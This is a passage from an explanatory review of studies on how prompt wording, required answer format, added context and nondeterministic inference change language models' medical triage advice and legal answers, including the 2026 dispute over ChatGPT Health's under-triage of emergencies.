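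It is also unclear whether the medical answers got worse. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% for GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, an older medical model, when the sentence structure changed. But those figures match its table of how often the models produced a valid response, which is not necessarily a correct one. The result is therefore weak evidence that wording changes medical judgment, because the meaning may have shifted and the figures may not measure correctness.

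A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) put 600 medical questions to five small models in five styles, including formal clinical language and plain everyday language. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model but had the lowest accuracy of the models highlighted, between 33% and 43.5%. On 77 of 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles. Hariprasad designed the styles to be equivalent but did not verify each rewrite as Alkaeed and colleagues did, so some differences between a model's answers may reflect small changes in meaning. The repeated wrong answers are easier to interpret because they are wrong even if the meaning shifted slightly.

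### When a colleague describes the patient

Doctors often write the text that a triage model reads, and their referral notes contain opinions as well as findings. *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing* (Omar, Naffaa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of cue in these notes, covering the patient's background, the clinical context and the way people described the case. Physicians wrote 30 vignettes, and the team rephrased each one three times so the results would not depend on one wording. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered more than 200,000 queries. The researchers graded 16 items in each answer against a physician-validated reference. With no cues added, agreement with the reference was 0.869.

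When the note described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. A dismissive comment from the referring doctor also reduced agreement with the reference, mainly by lowering the urgency the models assigned. The researchers detected no effect of race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status or a language barrier, although they had expected the patient's background to matter most. The large emergency-department study in the previous section found big effects of social labels, but the two studies used different models, specialties and descriptions.

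It is debatable whether a model should ignore these cues entirely. The referring doctor has met the patient, so the doctor's impression is evidence, and a specialist might give it some weight. But much of that impression rests on findings already in the note, so a model that lowers the urgency because of it may count the same evidence twice. Lowering the urgency for this reason also defeats the purpose of a referral, which is to get an independent view. The same problem may arise when a relative plays down the symptoms, as the next section discusses.

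The anxiety result is harder to justify. Anxious patients may be somewhat more likely to have symptoms with a psychological cause, but people with an undiagnosed disease also have good reason to be anxious. Mistaking disease for a psychological problem is a particular concern in rheumatology, because autoimmune disease often begins with fatigue and diffuse pain, which are easy to attribute to stress. If a model makes this mistake, the patient may wait longer for the blood tests that would reveal the disease.

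### Adding old reports to the file

Hospital software can automatically add a patient's earlier records to a prompt, and much of that history is irrelevant to the current problem. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, studied how this affects models that read images as well as text. They asked eight models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, using 500 normal and 500 abnormal cases. Each case included its current report, and they added up to five invented older ones, such as reports on a brain scan, a knee X-ray and a wrist ultrasound.

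Adding five reports barely affected the strongest models. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 86% to 84%, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. Accuracy fell much further in weaker models, from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google.

The researchers made all five added reports contradict the current X-ray, so the reports were normal if the X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray. A doctor would consider a chest X-ray from six months ago relevant, although it should not outweigh today's. The drop in the weaker models therefore reflects both distraction by irrelevant text and over-reliance on relevant but outdated text. The design makes the result more impressive for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which held steady even though all five reports pointed to the wrong answer.

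When the researchers replaced the current report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When the researchers replaced the X-ray instead and kept the original report, both models still matched the report's diagnosis 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

The models seem to have relied almost entirely on the text. A model that ignored the image and was right 83% of the time with true reports would be right about 17% of the time with reversed ones, which is what happened. This reliance is a serious weakness if a report ends up in the wrong patient's file. But it is partly sensible in ordinary cases, because GPT-5 scored 83% from the report alone and only 67% from the image alone. A false report also changes the information in the case, so this experiment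 provides little evidence about framing.

### What real people leave out

Software or researchers produced all the rewrites so far. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues let people use their own words. Their randomised trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written medical scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers.

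The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

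Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, down from 94.7% when it had the whole scenario. Llama 3's rate fell from 99.2% to 67.0% and Command R+'s from 90.8% to 73.2%. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people failed to pick out the correct suggestion from the several a model had offered.

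The models caused some of the errors. In two of the 30 conversations, the model based its answer on a single term that was not central to the case. In two others, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details.

In the most widely reported example, two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment). Bean and colleagues describe their messages as very similar, yet GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who got the right advice had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", while the other had a "terrible headache".

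The word "suddenly" adds medical information, because a headache that reaches its full strength almost at once is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. A doctor would find it more alarming than a terrible headache that built up over a day. So the two messages do not show that GPT-4o changed its advice because of style, and a single pair of conversations cannot rule out that its advice varies from run to run. GPT-4o still gave dangerous advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, and a doctor who had not heard how the pain began would have asked.

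The trial also casts doubt on conversation tests that use a model as the patient, as Gourabathina and colleagues did. When Bean's team replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They also behaved much more uniformly: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Real people vary more in what they mention and ask, so tests with simulated patients are likely to understate the harm this variation does.

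### Telling missing facts from changed style

Only two of these findings show an effect of style when the information stays the same, and both are limited. The effect of capitals and spacing was found in tests of four older models, and the effect of verified rewording in tests of 16 small models answering exam questions. The headache messages and the reversed X-ray reports are not evidence about style, because the facts differed. The anxious rheumatology patients are an intermediate case, because the note added information about the patient that did not change the physicians' reference answer.

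The clearest evidence on newer and larger models comes from another part of the X-ray study. Restrepo and colleagues asked the same question in four formats: a plain question, a role-play instruction, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured how well each model's answers agreed across the formats, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the experiment with old reports, GPT-5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.96, while LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.23. In the experiment with mismatched images and reports, which used slightly different prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.75. These results are encouraging for the stronger models, but the formats changed the instructions and not the patient's story, so a model with consistent answers here could still change its advice when a patient's message is frightened or misspelt.

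The public conversations from Bean's trial would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take each participant's opening message, add the missing facts in the participant's style, and send both versions to a current model. The improvement would measure the effect of the missing facts. If the completed message still did worse than the original scenario, the remaining gap would measure the effect of style. Doctors could read the same messages to show whether people handle them better than the model does, and a later section makes this comparison for other rewrites. Missing facts and style need different remedies. A model can fill in missing facts with follow-up questions, and developers can train it to do so, but these questions won't help if its advice changes because the patient typed in lower case.

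## Does the required answer format change the medical advice?

Requiring a model to answer with a single letter can make its medical advice better or worse, depending on the model and the case. This is a forced-choice format, in which the model must pick one option from a fixed list. Researchers often use this format because they can score a letter without interpreting it. In 2026 the format became central to a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. One research team reported that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed in more than half of emergencies. Another argued that much of this figure came from the way the test asked for answers.

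### The test behind the headline

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two vignettes for each of 30 scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. One vignette gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes a level of urgency: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now). Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and half were borderline cases with two acceptable levels.

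The team made 16 variants of each vignette by varying four details: the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. Between 9 and 11 January 2026 they gave ChatGPT Health all 960 prompts, each in a new conversation. Their log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

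The prompts followed one template, written as if by a patient who wanted to know how urgently to act. ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose exactly one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. The last line was an instruction to choose a letter even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask clarifying questions.

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health chose the right level in 93% of responses when the answer was B and 77% when it was C, but in only 35% when the patient could stay at home and 48% in emergencies. It chose C in the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, presented this as under-triage in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

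### Two illnesses and four vignettes

The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* give the results for each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt included measurements and in 15 of 16 when it gave only symptoms. It under-triaged the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses with laboratory results and in none of 16 without them. The 51.6% is the average of these four very different rates (81%, 94%, 31% and 0%).

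The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that an anonymous reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. In response, the team tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). It recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. These tests took place on 27 January, so they may have used a newer version of the service. The reviewer also objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variants barely affect its answers. This objection is right, because sending one asthma case 16 times with small changes gives a good estimate for that case but little information about other emergencies.

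The asthma result is still worrying. The patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which is a warning sign because people having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower it. ChatGPT Health correctly identified this sign in one response, but then reasoned that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

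The symptom-only version is harder to judge because it has the same correct answer but leaves out measurements that support it. This problem also affects the cases in which patients could stay at home, where 61 of the 83 responses that recommended too much care came from symptom-only vignettes. For a patient with a sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none when it included a negative strep test. Requiring that test before telling the patient to stay at home is defensible.

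### When a relative plays down the symptoms

Anchoring means being pulled towards an opinion, number or earlier judgment in the prompt. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses, compared with 8 of 240 without the remark. The rate of shifts therefore rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%. The researchers report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), which does not mean that a shift was 12 times as likely. The odds ratio calculated directly from the totals is about 4.5. The reported one comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same vignette, and the gap suggests that most of the shifts occurred in a few vignettes.

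The direction of the shifts is much less certain. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, about what chance would produce. The 40 include 8 shifts that occurred without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 that occurred with it were towards less urgent care. The remark clearly made borderline recommendations less stable, but there is little evidence that it made them less urgent overall.

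Of the 32 recommendations that shifted with the remark, 30 also stayed within the range the physicians had allowed. In borderline cases where either C or D was acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose one of the two in 382 of 384 responses. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, it under-triaged in 15 of 112 responses with the remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that strong clinical signs leave less room for influence. This fits the earlier point that a small change to the prompt changes a decision only when the model is already close to switching.

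A relative's opinion deserves less weight than the referring doctor's impression discussed in the previous section. A relative may know something useful, such as that the patient often wheezes like this, but saying that the symptoms are probably nothing adds no such information.

The patient's race and sex had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112, and the totals for women and men were identical to these. The race result is compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The template never described a patient as white, so the study compared prompts that included the word "Black" with prompts that didn't mention race.

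An irrelevant detail had a much larger effect on a safety banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none of 16 when it added normal blood tests, which are no evidence that he is safe. Other scenarios showed no consistent pattern, and for one patient the banner appeared more often with the blood tests. The researchers say the banner appeared less often when the risk was higher, but the evidence for this is weak. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses in the one scenario where the patient had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 in the one scenario where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method.

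### Letting the models answer in words

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format was responsible. They released their first results in March and added a second study in October that reversed one of the main findings.

The first study used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under restrictions like those in the original test, and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. The largest difference was on an asthma case, which the team ran 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could answer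 freely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in every run in both formats.

The researchers also tested the template's other restrictions separately, on a small set of asthma and ketoacidosis runs. Limiting the explanation to 150 words or ruling out clarifying questions did not lower any model's score. Allowing a free-text answer raised the number of correct answers out of 10 from 5 to 10 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 10 for Gemini 3 Flash.

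But GPT-5.2 can still treat asthma as an emergency when it must answer with a letter. The team also gave it the original symptom-only asthma prompt in all 16 variants, and it chose the emergency room every time. The first study's format effect therefore depended on how its asthma case was written.

Claude Opus 4.6 varied much more on the original prompts. It chose the emergency room in 7 of 16 variants for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. For ketoacidosis, it chose the emergency room in all 8 variants without the relative's remark but in only 1 of 8 with it. This anchoring effect is far larger than ChatGPT Health's, even though the case has only one correct answer. The result is based on only 16 responses, but it is a reason not to assume that other models resist anchoring in clear cases.

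### The result reverses

In the second study, the researchers gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only the baseline variants of the original 60 vignettes, with no remark from a relative and no barrier to care. They also rewrote each vignette as a natural patient message with the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models graded the free-text answers by converting each one into a letter.

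This time, free-text answers to patient messages were correct least often, at 78.7%, compared with 81.8% for the original prompt. When the models had to reply to the same messages with one letter, 84.4% of their answers were correct. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage.

The next table shows how often each of the four emergency vignettes was under-triaged. A range means that the two graders disagreed.

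| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, original wording, free text | Six models, patient message, free text | Six models, patient message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13/16 | 0/12 | 0–1/6 | 4–5/12 | 0/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15/16 | 8/12 | 5/6 | 12/12 | 10/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5/16 | 0/12 | 0/6 | 0/12 | 0/12 |
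| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0/16 | 0/12 | 1–5/6 | 6–9/12 | 0/12 |
| All four | 51.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The 50.0% for free text is close to the original 51.6%, but much of it comes from the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, which ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. For that case, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. None of the four letters matches this advice, because "today" falls between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". The graders often converted it to C, while the models chose D every time they had to pick a letter themselves. One grader put five of the six free-text answers to the original wording below D, while the other put only one.

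Grading cannot explain the original result in the same way. ChatGPT Health chose the letter C itself, and a patient who followed that recommendation could have waited two days. The re-test shows that other models' scores depend heavily on the format, but not that ChatGPT Health would have given safer advice in free text. The researchers had access only to the underlying models, not to the product. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies on the baseline variants they used, so the fair comparison is between the six models' 16.7% and ChatGPT Health's 25%, which is based on only four responses.

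The physicians also disagreed about the right answer. A single physician, who was also an author of the study, audited the re-test. This physician did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. The three physicians in the original study agreed closely with one another, but they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. An independent panel that had not seen either team's labels would be a better judge of the asthma case.

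### Where the format has its effect

Requiring a model to answer with a letter could change how it interprets the case, or only how it turns that interpretation into an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, investigated this in three small open models using the same 60 cases. With patient-style messages, allowing free-text answers raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 percentage points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

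The team trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from each model's internal activity. Using activity from the part of the prompt that described the patient, it ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time, whichever format followed. Just before the model chose a letter, the information about urgency was harder to recover, and the most active internal features mostly reflected the answer instructions. A simple preference for one letter did not explain the results, although reassigning the letters alone returned Gemma 3 4B to its free-text accuracy.

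These findings suggest that the format mainly affects the choice of answer. They are not conclusive, because a classifier can find information that the model does not use, and large commercial models may work differently. But they help explain how a model can describe a danger correctly and still choose the wrong letter, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma patient.

### Would a conversation help?

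OpenAI objected mainly that the test ruled out conversation. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), the company also pointed out that follow-up questions from either side can change the risk assessment.

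The re-test gives the objection some support. About 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60% said that whether the patient needed more urgent care depended on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading. The original template forced ChatGPT Health to decide without that information. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients also leave things out, so performance in ordinary use is unlikely to be better. The randomised trial in the previous section gives this reply some support, but it used older models, and its participants caused some of the errors.

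Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that could help settle this. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score the recommendation only at the end. Running the same cases with and without the follow-up questions would show how much conversation helps when the patient answers accurately, but not how often real patients answer accurately.

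### How to read a single error rate

An overall error rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 87.5% of the asthma responses, 15.6% of the ketoacidosis responses and none of those for the four classic emergencies. If asthma makes up a share $a$ of all emergencies, ketoacidosis a share $k$, and the classic emergencies the rest, then

$$\text{under-triage rate} = 0.875a + 0.156k$$

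The rate is the published 51.6% if it covers only asthma and ketoacidosis, and 17.2% if it covers all six scenarios, with each scenario weighted equally. Neither figure estimates how often the service fails real users in an emergency, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match the emergencies users bring to it. The rates for individual illnesses are more useful because they show that the asthma case needs attention and the stroke case does not.

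The same caution applies to results that look better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, found under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. The three models answered the same questions, so their rates can be compared, although each rests on only 50 responses. The drop from 51.6% to 8% does not measure OpenAI's progress, because the cases changed along with the model. To measure progress, researchers would have to test the newer model on the original vignettes, in the original format and at least one other.

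## Does the same question get the same answer twice?

Models usually give the same answer twice, but not reliably. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the comparison on respiratory questions mentioned above, put 150 questions to each model twice. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Major disagreements about urgency occurred for 1.3%, 3.3% and 5.3% of the questions, in the same order.

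The same question can get different answers because the software picks words at random, because servers round numbers differently from one moment to the next, or because the company has changed the model.

### Random draws

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but some newer models do not let users set the temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept the setting when called through Amazon's cloud service. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, the researchers could set the temperature for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5.

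### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A model computes its scores using a vast number of such additions.

Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chips group the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed does not help because a seed controls only the random draws.

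Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar option to SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

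Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed prompts one at a time and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed (0.19%), and in all 62 the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. By the temperature formula given earlier, the split between the two tokens was at most 51.2% to 48.8%. With bfloat16, a coarser number format that many servers use, the rounding errors were eight times as large and more choices changed.

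Such changes are rare at any one token but become likely over a long answer. At 0.19% per token, and assuming the changes are independent, a 500-token explanation has about a 61% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.9981^{500} \approx 0.61$). After the first change, the model continues from different text, and its reasoning may take another path. This could explain why models that reason at length are particularly sensitive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On one set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points for a small reasoning model and under 2 points for two models that do not reason at length. The standard deviation fell almost to zero when the computers used a more precise number format.

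When a model answers the same question differently, often only the wording changes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent three clinical prompts to two small models at temperature 0, with and without a fixed seed, for 12 conditions in all. When the server handled one request at a time, the 20 answers in each condition were identical. When it handled other requests at the same time, the answers varied in 4 of the 12 conditions. In the triage example, the answers differed on the type of shock but recommended the same action.

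A test at temperature 0 can also miss variation that appears under other conditions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that rounding affected about half of one model's token choices when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch held 8 or 16 requests, but none when the text was 512 tokens long. A hospital that tested only the longer text could wrongly conclude that its system always gives the same output for the same input.

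### Updates under the same name

Companies can also change a model without changing its name. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's accuracy on an insurance policy rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt and test software. It had made only two errors in 58 cases in March, so random variation could explain the change. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to be random, because its error rate on invented spacecraft rules fell from 10% to 1.5% after the March errors had proved highly repeatable. All three authors work for Aethis, a company developing a rule-based alternative to language models, so they have an interest in showing that the models are unstable.

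Model updates make it harder to interpret tests that run for weeks. *The Lawyer That Never Thinks* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) collected 12 answers to each question over 30 days and found low agreement. The study used each model's default settings and could not tell whether answers differed because of random sampling or updates.

### What voting can fix

By the formula given earlier, $2p(1-p)$, two runs disagree 18% of the time if the model picks one of two options with probability $p = 0.9$. One remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. The probability that a majority of three runs picks the option is

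$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 97.2% at $p = 0.9$. A majority of five picks it 99.1% of the time. The table extends the calculation to closer cases, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Chance of picking the option on one run | Two single runs disagree | Majority of three picks it | Majority of five picks it | Two majorities of five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
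| 80% | 32% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 10.9% |
| 60% | 48% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting over repeated runs works well when the model already gives one answer much more often than the others, but it does little for close cases. It also favours the model's most frequent answer, whether right or wrong. If the model gives the correct answer on 40% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will be correct only 31.7% of the time.

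Voting reduces randomness, but it doesn't reliably remove a shift caused by the prompt, and it can make that shift larger. Suppose a model calls a patient urgent on 60% of runs under one wording and 40% under another. Taking the majority answer from five runs changes those rates to 68.3% and 31.7%, so the gap grows from 20 points to almost 37. If the rates were 90% and 80%, voting would shrink the gap from 10 points to about 5. A hospital that adopts voting would therefore still need to run paired-case tests, using the voted answers.

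### Repeated triage decisions

*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, 2024) is the largest early test of repeated triage. It paired 391 simulated casualties with each of nine prompts and ran every combination through GPT-4 ten times in September 2023, which produced 35,102 usable answers. GPT-4 assigned each casualty one of four colour codes that set the order of treatment after a disaster. It gave the same code on all ten runs for only 49.3% of the combinations.

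Repeats of the same prompt accounted for 14% of the variation in the codes, differences between prompts for 4.1%, and differences between patients for most of the rest. Accuracy still ranged from 46.7% to 71.8% depending on the prompt (one table in the paper gives 72.0% as the maximum). The prompt can affect accuracy this much while accounting for little of the variation because most of the variation comes from the difference between the walking wounded and the dying. A prompt that moves a quarter of the patients by one priority level adds little to that total.

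Newer models more often give the same answer when a question is repeated, although the tests differ too much to measure the improvement. In the emergency-record audit described earlier, Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer on only 0.4% of repeated vignettes. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and three other models were consistent on about 93% to 94% of single-choice questions, but on only 72% to 84% of multiple-choice questions.

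Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 read notes from 50 invented calls to a nurse telephone line and assign each caller one of five levels of urgency. They ran each call ten times. The model was right every time on 28 calls, wrong every time on 12, and changed its answer at least once on the other 10. Its average accuracy of 65.8% implies that it was right about half the time on those 10. Even if taking the most common answer across the ten runs gave the right result for all of them, accuracy would reach only 76%.

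Repeated runs can vary in more serious ways when a model acts as well as advises. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu and colleagues also had the two small models place orders in a simulated record system, running each task five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in 43 of 50 tasks, and in 28 of those the code, recorded value, medication or dose differed between runs. In one task, it requested a gram of magnesium on one run and recorded an observation on another. At a temperature of 0.05, the clinical content never differed. The model passed only 18% of its runs at the higher temperature, so these are mostly inconsistent failures, and a more capable model might behave quite differently. The benchmark's grades did not reflect much of the variation, because in 22 of the 43 tasks every run received the same failing grade even though the orders differed.

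### Repeated legal questions

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the cases. They then asked three other models which party should win, running each question 20 times per model at temperature 0.

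| Model | Questions with at least one differing answer in 20 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The first column uses a strict standard, under which one different answer in 20 makes a question unstable. A model that gave the same answer to each question 99% of the time would still count as unstable on about 18% of them ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). For GPT-4o and Gemini, many of the unstable questions had only one or two different answers, so two runs would disagree much less often than one would guess from the column.

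The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%), a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature 0. A lower temperature therefore doesn't reliably indicate that one model will be more stable than another.

A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in the weight they gave the arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question changed between runs. Judges had also disagreed about all of these cases, so the results are weak evidence about routine legal questions. But a litigant who received one of these answers would see a confident, well-argued opinion, with no sign that another run might favour the other side.

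### Why close cases vary most

If a model chooses randomly between two options, picking the first with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest when the options are equally likely. Rounding errors can reverse a decision only when the gap between the top two scores is smaller than the error.

Two tests of models that grade other models' work fit this account. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grading model called Jev estimated the probability that an answer met a criterion. Over five identical passes, its verdict changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used a language model to compare answers from two closely matched models, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed when the researchers reran the test. The outcomes that stayed the same were those where one model had clearly won.

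A case that is close for a model need not be close for a doctor or a judge. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 11 or 12 expected by chance. The overlap should have been much larger if the unstable questions were simply the hardest ones, so most of the instability depended on which questions were close for each model.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

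A model that assigns one answer a high probability will give it consistently, whether or not it is right. In Franc's study, the prompt that produced the most consistent codes had the second-lowest accuracy, at 54.4%. When Simpson and colleagues reran the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong in March, ten times each, the model repeated its original wrong answer in all 70 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable model on the appeals, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o.

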